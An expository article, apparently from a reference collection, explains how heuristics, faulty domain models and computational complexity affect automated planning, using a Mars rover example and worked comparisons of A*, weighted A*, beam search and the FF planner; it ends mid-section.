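# Heuristics and faulty knowledge in autonomous decision-making

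## The parts of a decision mechanism and the faults they can contain

An autonomous system is a machine that selects and carries out its own actions with little human supervision. Planetary rovers, museum guide robots and driverless cars are all autonomous to some degree. The decision mechanism is the part that selects the actions. In many of these machines, it applies a general reasoning procedure to a written description of the world, which lists the objects in it, the actions the machine can take, and what each action changes.

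Exact reasoning over such a description usually takes too long for a working machine. Designers therefore use heuristics, which are rules or estimates that save computation by guiding, narrowing or replacing the exact procedure. In *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* (2005), Benjamin Lussier and colleagues at LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse argued that heuristics are almost unavoidable, and that they may sacrifice correctness and completeness to make a problem tractable. The machine then answers in time, but it may answer wrongly or miss a solution. The written description also has faults, some of which survive testing. Lussier and his colleagues called for work on dependable ways of formulating knowledge and on techniques for handling the faults that remain.

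### Knowledge and inference

A decision mechanism consists of knowledge and an inference mechanism, the general procedure that draws conclusions or plans from the knowledge. A planner is the clearest example. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues, 2011) divides it into a domain model and a planning engine. The domain model describes the objects, the possible actions on them and the constraints, and the engine reasons over this model. The engine contains no knowledge of a particular domain, so the same engine can plan for a rover or a warehouse if it is given the relevant domain model.

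Engineers mostly write domain models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for a planning competition. A separate file, the problem instance, holds the starting situation and the goal of one mission, so a single domain model serves every mission. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017) note in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* that engineers can swap one planning engine for another that uses the same notation without changing the rest of the system.

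### A rover with two sites to photograph

Suppose a rover must photograph two sites, A and B, transmit both pictures and return to base. A fact is a statement such as at(base) or picture(A). A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. In PDDL, the initial state is written as a list of facts, and any fact missing from the list is assumed to be false. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) and most other planning papers call this the closed-world assumption. So the list {at(base)} describes a rover that is at base, has no pictures, has sent nothing and has its antenna folded.

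An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the rover can perform it, and effects, the facts that it makes true or false. The domain model for this rover has four kinds of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| drive(x, y) | at(x) | at(y) | at(x) |
| photograph(x) | at(x) | picture(x) | – |
| raise-antenna | none | antenna-raised | – |
| transmit(x) | picture(x) | sent(x) | – |

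In set notation, an action $a$ is applicable in a state $s$ exactly when $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and performing it leads to the state

$$(s \setminus \mathrm{eff}^-(a)) \cup \mathrm{eff}^+(a),$$

that is, the old state minus the facts the action makes false, plus the facts it makes true. Driving from base to A turns {at(base)} into {at(A)}. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, here {sent(A), sent(B), at(base)}. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each one is applicable in the state that the previous one leaves behind, and whose last state contains the goal. This one will do:

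1. drive(base, A)
2. photograph(A)
3. drive(A, B)
4. photograph(B)
5. transmit(A)
6. transmit(B)
7. drive(B, base)

No shorter plan exists, since the goal takes two photographs, two transmissions and at least three drives.

An engine could find this plan by brute force. With $n$ sites, the rover is in one of $n+1$ places, each site is in one of three conditions (no picture, picture taken, picture sent), and the antenna is up or down, which makes $2(n+1)3^n$ states. That is 54 states for two sites and about 146 billion for twenty. With twenty sites, an engine that has to answer soon will examine only a small fraction of the states.

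A heuristic decides which small part of the possible plans the engine searches. It may be an estimate of the steps remaining. For example, the engine can count the photographs still to take and the transmissions still to make, then extend the half-finished plans with the lowest count first. At the start this count is four, well below the seven steps needed, because it ignores driving. A heuristic may also be a rule, such as "send each picture before leaving the site where the rover took it". That rule excludes many orderings but still allows a seven-step plan for the mission above. If site A were behind a ridge, out of sight of the orbiter that relays the pictures, and the domain model included that fact, the rover could still carry the picture to B and send both from there. The rule forbids this, so the engine would report that no plan exists.

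That rule could be classed as knowledge or as inference, because it is a statement about rovers and pictures but acts inside the search. Lenat (1982), in *Heuretics*, classed heuristics as knowledge. He wrote that builders of expert systems credited their programs' performance to a body of knowledge made up of facts and of informal rules that steer the program towards plausible paths. Powell and colleagues likewise count search heuristics, along with the domain model, as a planner's knowledge. Concerns about inference can also shape the domain model. Vallati and McCluskey (2021), in *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models*, report that engineers usually rewrite a domain model for speed once they have tested it, and that different engines behave very differently on the same model. Even the order in which a file lists its elements can change how fast a planner runs. A line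 in a domain model may be there because it is true of the rover or because some engine ran faster with it, and whoever maintains the file years later may not be able to tell which.

### Sound, complete, and wrong

*On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, a 2004 companion paper by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, uses three properties to characterise an inference mechanism. A mechanism is sound if every answer it gives follows from the knowledge it started with. It is complete if it eventually finds an answer whenever the knowledge implies one. The engine with the picture-sending rule is not complete, as the ridge example showed. A mechanism is tractable if the time and memory it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. According to the paper, state-space search and constraint-based planning are usually sound and complete, while neural networks are not.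 Tractability is often unattainable for the problems that interest robot builders, so designers sometimes give up some soundness or completeness.

The 2004 definition of soundness requires conclusions to be true only "under the system assumptions", so a sound engine can still produce a plan that fails. On the real rover, the antenna must be up before the radio can reach anything, but the domain model omits this precondition for transmit (see the table). The engine makes no error, since every step of its seven-step plan is applicable according to the domain model and the last state contains the goal. But no action in the model requires a raised antenna, so the plan lacks the eighth step that would raise it. The rover transmits twice through a folded antenna and drives home, and nobody receives a picture.

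A decision is "correct" here if it does what the system's designers intended in the real world, which requires accurate knowledge as well as sound inference. Neither more computing power nor checking the plan step by step against the same domain model would have helped. An engine that guarantees the shortest plan is certain to leave out raise-antenna, whereas a less rigorous one might have included it by chance.

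McCluskey and colleagues have a test that catches the omission. It checks whether, in a real situation where an action's listed preconditions hold, the machine could perform the action and bring about its listed effects. The knowledge is accurate if every action passes and the facts in the problem instance are also true. Transmit fails the test when the antenna is folded. The domain model is still consistent, meaning that all of it would be true in some imaginable world (one where a rover's radio works with the antenna down), so a check that looks only for contradictions will pass it. Their paper also uses "complete" in a different sense for the domain model, to mean that the plans it allows are exactly the acceptable ones, so a complete engine can have an incomplete domain model.

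An inaccurate domain model leads to flawed plans or to none at all. A missing plan is easier to deal with because somebody notices it. The folded antenna is an example of what *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark for plans written by language models, calls a latent failure. The action violates no stated precondition, and nothing observable goes wrong when the machine performs it. The benchmark's example is a cake made without baking powder. Mixing and baking both succeed, but the cake does not rise. Many robots replan when a step fails, but no step fails in these cases, so they don't replan. Planning research has mostly set aside the problem of inaccurate domain models. According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), most planning algorithms and heuristics assume that the model is complete and correct.

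### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out engineers' standard terms for what happened to the rover. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error. On the rover, the fault is the missing precondition. The error arises when the rover performs transmit(A) and its memory gains sent(A), which is false. The failure is that the pictures never arrive. This counts as a failure even though the rover did exactly what its domain model allowed, because the definition also covers cases where the specification itself misdescribed what the system was for.

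A fault that has not yet produced an error is dormant. Suppose the test team always started the rover with its antenna up, because it was already up in the laboratory. Every test mission would succeed, and the fault would still be in the rover when it reached Mars. A development fault still present when the system goes into use is a residual fault, and engineers have good reason to expect some. *Fault tolerant planning*, a later article from the Toulouse laboratory, states that despite advances in formal verification and intensive testing, it is still not possible to guarantee that a complex autonomous robot has no residual faults.

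### Where the faults come from

*Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems* sorts the internal faults of a decision mechanism by where they enter.

Some faults are in the inference mechanism, either in its design or in its programming. For example, an engine might discard any drive back to a place the rover has already visited, on the theory that loops waste time. This rule is a heuristic, but it is also a design fault, because this mission ends where it began and the engine never finds a plan. A programming fault could be in the code for the drive action, which might add the new location but fail to delete the old one. After a drive to site B, the engine's state would still list the rover as at base, so the engine would leave out the drive home.

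Design faults in the knowledge arise when its designers overlook or misjudge something. They may overlook a situation, such as the antenna being folded when it is time to transmit. They may also choose a bad decision criterion. For example, if the domain model ranks routes by length alone, the rover will take the shortest route even if it crosses loose sand.

A knowledge programming fault occurs when developers have the right idea but encode it wrongly. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) gives examples from domain models that language models wrote, including one with two facts, "tile-clear" and "tile-free", that mean the same thing. On the rover, raise-antenna might make "antenna-raised" true while transmit requires "antenna-up". Under the closed-world assumption, "antenna-up" then stays false, and the engine finds no plan. The missing antenna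 precondition could be either a design fault or a programming fault. It is a design fault if nobody thought of the folded antenna, and a programming fault if somebody did but left out the line. The file looks the same in both cases, but a proofreader who checked it against the design notes would catch only the programming fault.

The last source is wrong information that the machine acquires in operation. Suppose the rover's wheels slip and it stops three metres short of A, but its state contains at(A), so it photographs the wrong rock. Stored records can also be wrong. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes planning repairs at a lunar base where the inventory lists a spare power module that turns out to be unserviceable. The paper's formal model keeps such records separate from trusted knowledge and makes no assumption about whether they are true.

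How common each kind is depends heavily on who or what wrote the domain model. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that learns a PDDL domain model from recorded robot demonstrations. Of the domain models that failed during learning, 39% lacked a critical action and 35% had an action whose preconditions and effects contradicted each other; a refinement loop caught all of these. In use, 53.4% of planning failures came from vision errors that gave the planner a wrong initial state, 33.3% from missing actions or facts, and the rest from misread goals. The percentages for planning failures are consistent with as few as fifteen failures, so they can't support a general estimate. Even so, gaps in the knowledge still caused failures after the loop had removed every fault it could detect.

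### Faults and surroundings

A rover can also fail because conditions on Mars are difficult. The Santa Fe Institute once collected seventeen definitions of robustness. Lussier and colleagues defined it more narrowly as correct service despite adverse situations caused by an uncertain environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change in the light. They defined fault tolerance as correct service despite faults in the system itself, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software defect. They conceded that the two are hard to separate in practice, especially for sensors and other devices exposed to the outside world. Coping with incorrect knowledge is a matter of robustness if the rover could not have observed the relevant fact, and of fault tolerance if a defect in the system introduced the wrong fact.

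In 2009, the Mars rover Spirit broke through a sulphate crust and sank, and months of recovery commands failed to free it. The environment appears to have caused the accident. If a planner had chosen the route using a domain model that listed the crust as firm ground, the same accident would have involved a knowledge fault.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Replanning works well when the rover meets a boulder, because the rover adds the boulder to its state and the engine finds a way round it. It doesn't fix the antenna fault, since the engine still has the same domain model and goal and will leave the antenna folded again. Huang and colleagues describe the on-board autonomy that has flown on spacecraft so far as executing task models that engineers wrote and verified before launch, and going into a safe hold when it meets a fault outside those models. This cruder protection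 depends on something revealing the fault, so a transmission that appears to succeed doesn't trigger it.

Help with the antenna therefore has to come from outside the faulty domain model: a person who compares the model with the real rover, a safety bag (a separate component that blocks commands which break stated safety rules), a second domain model that other people built differently, or a repair. Dependability engineers divide such measures into fault prevention, fault removal, fault tolerance and fault forecasting (estimating how many faults remain and what they are likely to do). The 2005 call for dependable formulation of knowledge belongs to prevention and removal. The accompanying call for techniques against residual faults belongs mainly to tolerance, though removal can continue after a system enters service. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour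 and Bercher, 2026) describes the detection and repair of errors in PDDL domain models as "an active line of research".

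## Why exact decision-making is rarely affordable

A rover that can be in any of 10 places, and whose domain model has 20 other facts that are each either true or false, has 10 × 2²⁰ possible states, or about 10 million. A computer that examines a million states a second can examine them all in about ten seconds. With 60 such facts there are about 10¹⁹ states, and the same computer needs about 365,000 years. Sixty facts is not many for a domain model. The rover's model would need that many just to record which of 20 sites it has photographed, which of 20 rocks it has drilled, and which of 20 heaters and instruments are on.

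Faster hardware helps only a little, because every extra fact doubles the number of states. A computer a thousand times faster can handle about ten more facts in the same time.

There are too many states for a planner to examine every one, but it may not need to. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, yet a child can sort the pack in a few minutes while considering only a handful of them. A clever enough planner might be able to do the same with missions. Showing that no planner can would require a result that covers every possible planner. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, comes close to providing one.

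### The cost of planning in general

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that even in one of the simplest kinds of planning, deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete. STRIPS is an early planning notation that strongly influenced PDDL. "Propositional" means that it has no variables, so drive(x, y) becomes a separate action for each pair of places. The planner knows its exact starting state, and every action has one certain outcome.

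A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. It is PSPACE-complete if every other problem in PSPACE can also be translated into it quickly. A planner that answered every planning question quickly could therefore be used to solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly, including all those in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

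Bylander used a halving procedure to show that planning needs little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, the procedure tries every state as a possible halfway point and checks each half the same way. For the rover with 60 facts, the halving goes about 64 levels deep, so the procedure has to remember only about 64 states at a time, or roughly half a kilobyte. But it takes a very long time, since there are 10¹⁹ halfway points to try at the top level alone.

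Planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, because the workings of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can be written as a planning task. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table of rules for what to write and which way to move. In the planning version, facts record which symbol each cell holds and where the head is, and each rule becomes three small actions. The goal is that the machine accepts its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine would accept, so a planner that determines whether there is a plan has also determined the result of the computation. None of these actions needs more than two preconditions and two effects, so planning can be very hard even when the domain model is very simple.

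Plans can also be extremely long. Suppose the goal is to turn on a row of switches that all start off. The rover may turn on a switch only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns all of those off. The row therefore counts upwards in binary, so three switches take seven steps and $n$ switches take $2^n - 1$. Sixty switches take more than 10¹⁸ steps, so a rover that flipped one a second would need longer than the age of the universe. No search method can help, because there is only one plan and the difficulty is in carrying it out. Real missions seldom need such long plans. The shortest plan for photographing twenty sites with the domain model of the previous section has 61 steps.

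PSPACE-completeness is strong evidence that a problem is hard, but not proof. Bylander noted that nobody had shown that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, differs from PSPACE. A proof that P differs from NP would be enough, since PSPACE contains NP, but that question was still open when Lance Fortnow reviewed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that the two differ but doesn't expect to live to see a proof. Bylander also pointed out that "robots don't have the time to perform intractable computations", and for engineers it makes little difference whether a fast method is impossible or merely unknown.

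### When the rover is unsure of its state

Planning is harder for real rovers, because their wheels slip and their sensors miss things. *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) describes how much computation uncertainty adds, combining earlier results with a new one for the case where the machine can observe some facts but not others.

| Outcomes of actions | What the machine can observe | What the plan must achieve | Complexity |
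|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, with a known start | Not needed | The goal | PSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain | Everything | The goal, with probability 1 | EXP-complete |
| Uncertain | Nothing | The goal, with probability 1 | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Uncertain | Some facts | The goal, with probability 1 | 2-EXP-complete |
| Uncertain, with known probabilities | Nothing, or some facts | The goal, with at least a given probability | Undecidable |

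EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, EXPSPACE is the class solvable with exponential memory, and 2-EXP allows time that is an exponential of an exponential. Planning takes more computation when outcomes are uncertain, because the plan has to branch, with one continuation if the rover reaches site A and another if it stops short. It also takes more when the rover can't observe everything, because the planner has to track the set of states the rover might be in, which Rintanen calls a belief state. For example, if the antenna has no sensor, the rover may have to plan for both antenna positions at once after a rough drive. Twenty true-or-false facts give about a million states, but the number of sets of those states has more than 315,000 digits.

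These results are firmer than the one for plain planning. Mathematicians proved in the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time algorithm, so an EXP-complete problem is intractable whether or not P equals NP.

The last row of the table comes from *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003). Undecidable means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time. Rintanen explains that a longer plan may always raise the chance of success a little further, so failing to find a good enough plan never rules out a longer one that would be. The result applies to machines that operate for an infinite or indefinite time with only probabilistic information about their state. A fixed limit on the length of the mission makes the problem decidable, so a rover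 that must finish by sunset faces a decidable problem, although solving it still takes a great deal of computation.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Completeness results sort problems into classes but don't establish how many steps a given problem takes. For that, theorists often relied on an assumption about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with $n$ yes/no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition gives required values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its required value. The question is whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes $2^n$ steps. In *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Cook (2026) uses the example of an algorithm published by Monien and Speckenmeyer in 1985, which needs about $1.618^n$ steps. For 60 variables, that is 3.5 trillion steps instead of a billion billion, but the growth is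 still exponential.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that this could never fundamentally change: for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ in the worst case. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted it. Leaving aside a polynomial factor, the model's algorithm runs in time

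$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})},$$

where the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation, whose core an internal Claude model had found ten days before OpenAI's announcement, with no human input. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

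Many claims that no algorithm can solve a problem faster relied on the exponential time hypothesis, and its refutation leaves them without support. Fortnow lists some of them in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) and points out that they may still be true. One implied that no algorithm could find $k$ people who all know each other in a large network much faster than by trying every group of $k$. Planning has lost an argument of this kind too. Bylander translated 3-SAT into planning tasks in which no action ever makes a fact false. Together with the hypothesis, that translation implied that such tasks need exponential time, but this argument no longer works.

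Bylander's theorems don't depend on the hypothesis. They rest on translations between problems, which are still valid, so planning is still PSPACE-complete and the restricted tasks are still NP-complete. The new algorithm's gain also doesn't carry over to NP problems in general. Fortnow's post gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, where translating into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. Planning has a similar difficulty, because a planner that translates its task into a logic puzzle needs a separate variable for each fact at each step. A task with 60 facts and 50 steps needs 3,000 variables.

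The algorithm is also of no practical use to a rover. The day after the announcement, Szeider used the original paper's parameters in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* to work out when the algorithm starts to do more than try every choice. The version that achieves the bound above searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so it is brute force on any input that fits in a computer's memory. The $o(n)$ in Anthropic's title likewise describes growth as $n$ tends to infinity and guarantees nothing for a puzzle of a particular size. Theorists may find versions with lower thresholds, but Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that none will ever beat the methods that practical solvers already use.

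### Doing without heuristics

Lussier and colleagues called heuristics almost unavoidable, but a fair number of problems can be solved without them. The rover with 20 facts is one example. It can use breadth-first search, which examines every state one step from the start, then every state two steps away, and so on. This method is sound, complete and certain to find a shortest plan, and ten seconds is an acceptable wait for a slow vehicle. Even given an hour, however, the same computer can handle only about 28 facts. Engineers can keep a state space small by leaving facts out of the domain model, but an omission of that sort is why the rover lost its pictures in the previous section.

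Engineers could also do the computation before the mission. A thousand computers working for eight hours can handle a rover model with about 41 facts. They can also store the best action for every state in a table, so the rover only has to look it up. The table takes about 10 megabytes for 20 facts, but for 60 it would fill more than eleven million one-terabyte disks. It also works only for the goal and domain model used to compute it, so if somebody later finds the missing antenna precondition, engineers have to compute the table again.

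Special-purpose algorithms do better where they exist. The photographing rover doesn't need search. It can visit each site in turn, photograph it, transmit the picture, and drive home at the end. With the domain model as written, this method always yields a shortest plan, however many sites there are. Bylander mentions a similar method for rearranging stacks of blocks: put every block on the table, then build the new stacks from the bottom up. This always works, although finding the shortest rearrangement is NP-hard.

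Such recipes can fail when details of the domain change. For instance, the ridge that hides site A from the orbiter breaks the photographing recipe, just as it broke the picture-sending rule in the previous section. If the drives differ in length and the rover has to keep the total distance down, it faces the travelling salesman problem, for which the best known exact algorithms take roughly $2^n$ time. Somebody has to notice each such change and write a new algorithm. Separating the engine from the domain model was meant to avoid this work.

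### Restricting the language

A more ambitious idea is to keep the general engine and restrict what people can write in the domain model, so that hard problems never arise. Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, found that the computation needed for one kind of inference was "perilously sensitive to small changes" in the language used to express the knowledge. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, generalized this into the principle that the more a language can express, the harder it is to reason with correctly.

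Either-or statements can make exact reasoning take too much computation. Suppose a lunar robot knows that a spare part is in locker 1 or locker 2. To draw a conclusion, it may have to consider both cases. With 30 such statements, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion (Brachman and Levesque, lecture slides, 2005). Languages that allow efficient reasoning exclude such statements, so the robot's designers can't record that the part is in one of the two lockers. They can only record a specific locker, which may be wrong, or leave the location out.

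Doyle and Patil objected to this approach in 1991, arguing that restricting a general-purpose language until all reasoning is fast "destroys the generality of the language" and leaves some applications without concepts they need. Bylander thought his results supported them, because the restrictions that make planning tractable are so severe. In one tractable language, actions have no preconditions. In another, preconditions must be positive and each action may change only one fact. This excludes driving, which changes two facts because the vehicle leaves one location and arrives at another.

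A third tractable language allows each action at most one precondition, as long as the number of goals stays below a fixed limit. Working backwards from three goals, an engine can replace each with at most one earlier condition, so it never has to track more than three. The rover's faulty domain model from the previous section fits this language, but the corrected model does not, because transmit needs both a picture and a raised antenna. An engineer who had committed to this language for speed would have had to leave the fault in or distort the model in some other way to get round it. Guaranteeing fast inference can therefore make the knowledge less accurate, so that the rover quickly proves that a useless plan will work.

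The complexity of some of these languages is still unknown. Bylander guessed that planning would be easier than PSPACE if actions had a single effect and a small fixed number of preconditions, but later work showed that it is PSPACE-complete even with two preconditions. For one precondition and one effect, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that the problem is NP-hard but its exact class is unknown. They used a logic solver to look for tasks whose shortest plans are very long. The longest of these plans has 29 actions with five facts and 39 with six, and the six-fact computation took about two weeks on one processor core.

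A machine can avoid heuristics if it has few facts, a fixed task known in advance, or a domain with its own algorithm. There is no known way to avoid them in a general-purpose planner that must accept whatever domain model and goal its operators supply and answer before a deadline.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these theorems are about the worst case, so they may not tell us much about routine decisions on Mars. Bylander himself noted that NP-complete problems appeared to be hard only within narrow ranges, and he had shown elsewhere that an algorithm could efficiently solve most planning tasks drawn from certain random distributions. Fortnow's December post similarly allows that even if P and NP differ, solvers may work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

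Planning can be practical even though it is PSPACE-complete, but heuristics are a large part of what makes the fast programs fast. Practical solvers for problems like 3-SAT use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition that rules out the combination of values responsible. A heuristic decides which variable to guess next. The solver is still sound and complete, but it has no useful guarantee on its running time. Completeness is therefore little help to a rover that has to move in ten minutes if the search would take an hour to find a plan.

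Missions also aren't a random sample of tasks, because engineers choose them and try to get as much as possible out of the battery and the daylight. The hard cases of many NP-complete problems lie between tasks with plenty of slack and tasks that are plainly impossible, and an ambitious mission may well fall there. The average difficulty over all tasks would then be a poor guide to the difficulty of that mission.

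Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in the 1950s that people face the same limits and deal with them sensibly. Choosing the best option means comparing all the options, and people have neither the time nor the information for that. Somebody selling a house settles on a price that would be good enough, takes the first offer that reaches it, and lowers the price if no such offer comes. Simon called this satisficing. In planning, it usually means accepting any plan that reaches the goal, which can take much less computation than finding the best one. When actions have no preconditions, for example, finding some plan is easy, but Bylander showed that finding a shortest one can be NP-hard. Satisficing in this sense isn't always enough, because in general even deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. The rover may then have to accept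 a lesser goal, as Simon's seller accepts a lower price. If it has found no way to photograph both sites after ten minutes, it may photograph only A and drive home.

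## What search heuristics give up

Suppose engineers have corrected the rover's domain model, so that the transmit action now requires a raised antenna and the rest of the model is also true. The planner still needs a heuristic to find a plan in time. What the rover loses by relying on one depends on how accurate the heuristic is and how the planner uses it.

A planner can use a heuristic to order the search, examining promising states first and keeping the others for later. If the search is systematic and the state space is finite, ordering loses no solutions, because the planner eventually examines every state the rover can reach. A planner can also use a heuristic to prune the search, discarding unpromising states for good, and one of those may have been on the only route to the goal. The planner may also stop before it has examined every state, because it has found a plan or run out of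 time, leaving the rover with a plan that may not be the best one, or with no plan.

### Four ways to search one graph

Suppose the rover is at S and has to reach G through either A or B. The legs through A cost 1 and 10, for a total of 11. The legs through B cost 3 each, so that route has the lower total cost, 6. A heuristic h estimates the remaining cost to G from each place: h(A) = 1, h(B) = 3 and h(G) = 0. The estimate for B is exact, but the one for A is 9 too low.

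Most search methods keep a list of open states, which they have reached but not yet explored. At each step they take one state off the list and add the states it leads to. Planning researchers call this expanding the state. The search ends when it takes the goal state off the list.

Greedy best-first search always expands the open state with the lowest h. After S, it expands A, whose h is 1, because the next lowest is 3. This adds G to the list with an h of 0, so the search takes G next and returns a route with a path cost of 11. The search does not count the cost of the path so far, so the high cost of the leg from A to G does not affect its choice.

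A*, which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, takes the open state with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to $n$. A scores 1 + 1 = 2 and B scores 3 + 3 = 6, so A* also expands A first. G then joins the list with a score of 11. B's score is lower, so A* expands B, finds the route that costs 6, and returns that one.

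A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. Hansen and Zhou (2011) state in *Anytime Heuristic Search* the standard result that A* with an admissible heuristic always returns a lowest-cost route. In this graph, the true remaining cost from B is 3. If h(B) is no higher than that, B scores at most 6, so A* examines B before it accepts a route costing 11. If h(B) were 9, B would score 12 and A* would return the route through A.

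A* can be slow, because it spends most of its time telling apart routes that are all close to the best. Weighted A* saves some of that time by multiplying the estimate by a weight $w$ greater than 1:

$$f'(n) = g(n) + w\,h(n).$$

This makes states that seem close to the goal more attractive. With a weight of 3, A scores 1 + 3 = 4 and B scores 3 + 9 = 12. The search expands A, which gives G a score of 11. Since 11 is less than 12, the search returns the route through A without expanding B.

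The result is worse than A*'s, but there is a limit to how bad it can get. If $h$ is admissible, the route costs at most $w$ times the cheapest one, here 3 × 6 = 18. To see why, let $C^*$ be the cost of the cheapest route. Until the search has completed that route, some state $n$ on it is on the open list, and the search has reached $n$ by a cheapest path. For that state,

$$g(n) + w\,h(n) \;\le\; w\,\bigl(g(n) + h(n)\bigr) \;\le\; w\,C^*.$$

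The first step holds because $w$ is greater than 1, and the second because $h$ is admissible. Since h(G) = 0, G's score is the cost of the route to it. The search takes G off the list only when no open state has a lower score, so the cost of that route is at most $wC^*$. In the example, the state $n$ is B, with a score of 12.

The bound is a worst case. With a weight of 2, B scores 9, so the search expands it before accepting G, and the rover gets the lowest-cost route. Greedy search has no such bound. If the leg from A to G cost 1,000, greedy search would return a route costing 1,001, while weighted A* with a weight of 3 would go back to B and return the route costing 6.

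If a rockfall blocks the way from A to G and the domain model records it, A becomes a dead end, a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. All three methods still expand A first, find no way from it to G, and then take B from the list.

Beam search can't do that. It moves through the graph one layer at a time and keeps only a fixed number of states with the best estimates in each layer. This number, called the width, limits memory use, whereas a list of open states can grow until it fills the computer's memory. With a width of 1, the search keeps A and discards B. A has no successors, so the search ends without finding a route, although one exists. An admissible heuristic doesn't prevent this, because h(A) = 1 is still not an overestimate when the true remaining cost is now infinite. A width of 2 would have been enough here, but a width of 3 would fail if the layer contained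 three dead ends with better estimates than B.

| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Cost of route found | Cost with A–G blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy best-first search, $h$ | 1 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| A*, $g + h$ | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted A*, $g + 3h$ | 4 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Beam search of width 1, $h$ | 1 | 3 | 11 | none found |

The methods also differ in what a failure means. If A* empties its list of states to explore in a finite state space, it has proved that the domain model allows no plan, and the operators can stop looking. If beam search ends without finding a plan, or A* reaches its time limit, a plan may still exist. Software that reports all three outcomes as "no plan" could lead operators to abandon a mission that was possible.

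### Estimates from an easier problem

A planner that accepts any domain model has to compute its estimates from the model. The usual method is to simplify the problem, solve the simplified version, and use the length of that solution as the estimate. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes a planner that works this way. FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at the international planning competition in 2000, and its heuristic is still a standard point of comparison.

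FF makes the problem easier by ignoring delete effects, the facts that an action makes false. In this relaxed version, a rover that drives from base to A is then in both places. If the mission is to photograph two sites and transmit the pictures, the relaxed plan has seven steps: the rover drives from base to A and from base to B, photographs both sites, raises the antenna and transmits twice. The real mission takes eight steps because the rover also has to drive back to base. Counting only the remaining photographs and transmissions, as in the first section, gives four.

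To find a relaxed plan, FF starts with the facts that are true now, adds every fact that one action could make true, and repeats this until all the goals appear. It then works backwards from the goals, choosing an action to produce each fact it needs. Since no action in the relaxed problem removes a fact, these choices never conflict, and the computation takes polynomial time.

Every real plan is also a relaxed plan, so the shortest relaxed plan is never longer than the shortest real one. The length of the shortest relaxed plan would be an admissible estimate, but finding that plan is NP-hard. FF instead uses the relaxed plan its procedure produces, which may not be the shortest. FF's estimate can therefore be too high, so it doesn't guarantee a shortest real plan.

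The estimate depends on how the planner handles multiple goals. HSP, an earlier planner, used the same relaxation as FF but estimated the steps for each goal separately and added them up. Suppose the rover has both pictures but its antenna is folded. It needs three more steps to raise the antenna and transmit twice. HSP counts raising the antenna once for each transmission, so it estimates four steps. FF builds one relaxed plan for both goals and gets three.

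### How FF gets stuck

FF's main search method is enforced hill-climbing. From the current state, it runs a breadth-first search until it finds a state with a strictly lower estimate. It adds the steps to that state to the plan, continues from there, and discards the alternatives. This is very fast when a better state is always close by. In the competition's logistics tasks, the next better state was usually one step away and very rarely three.

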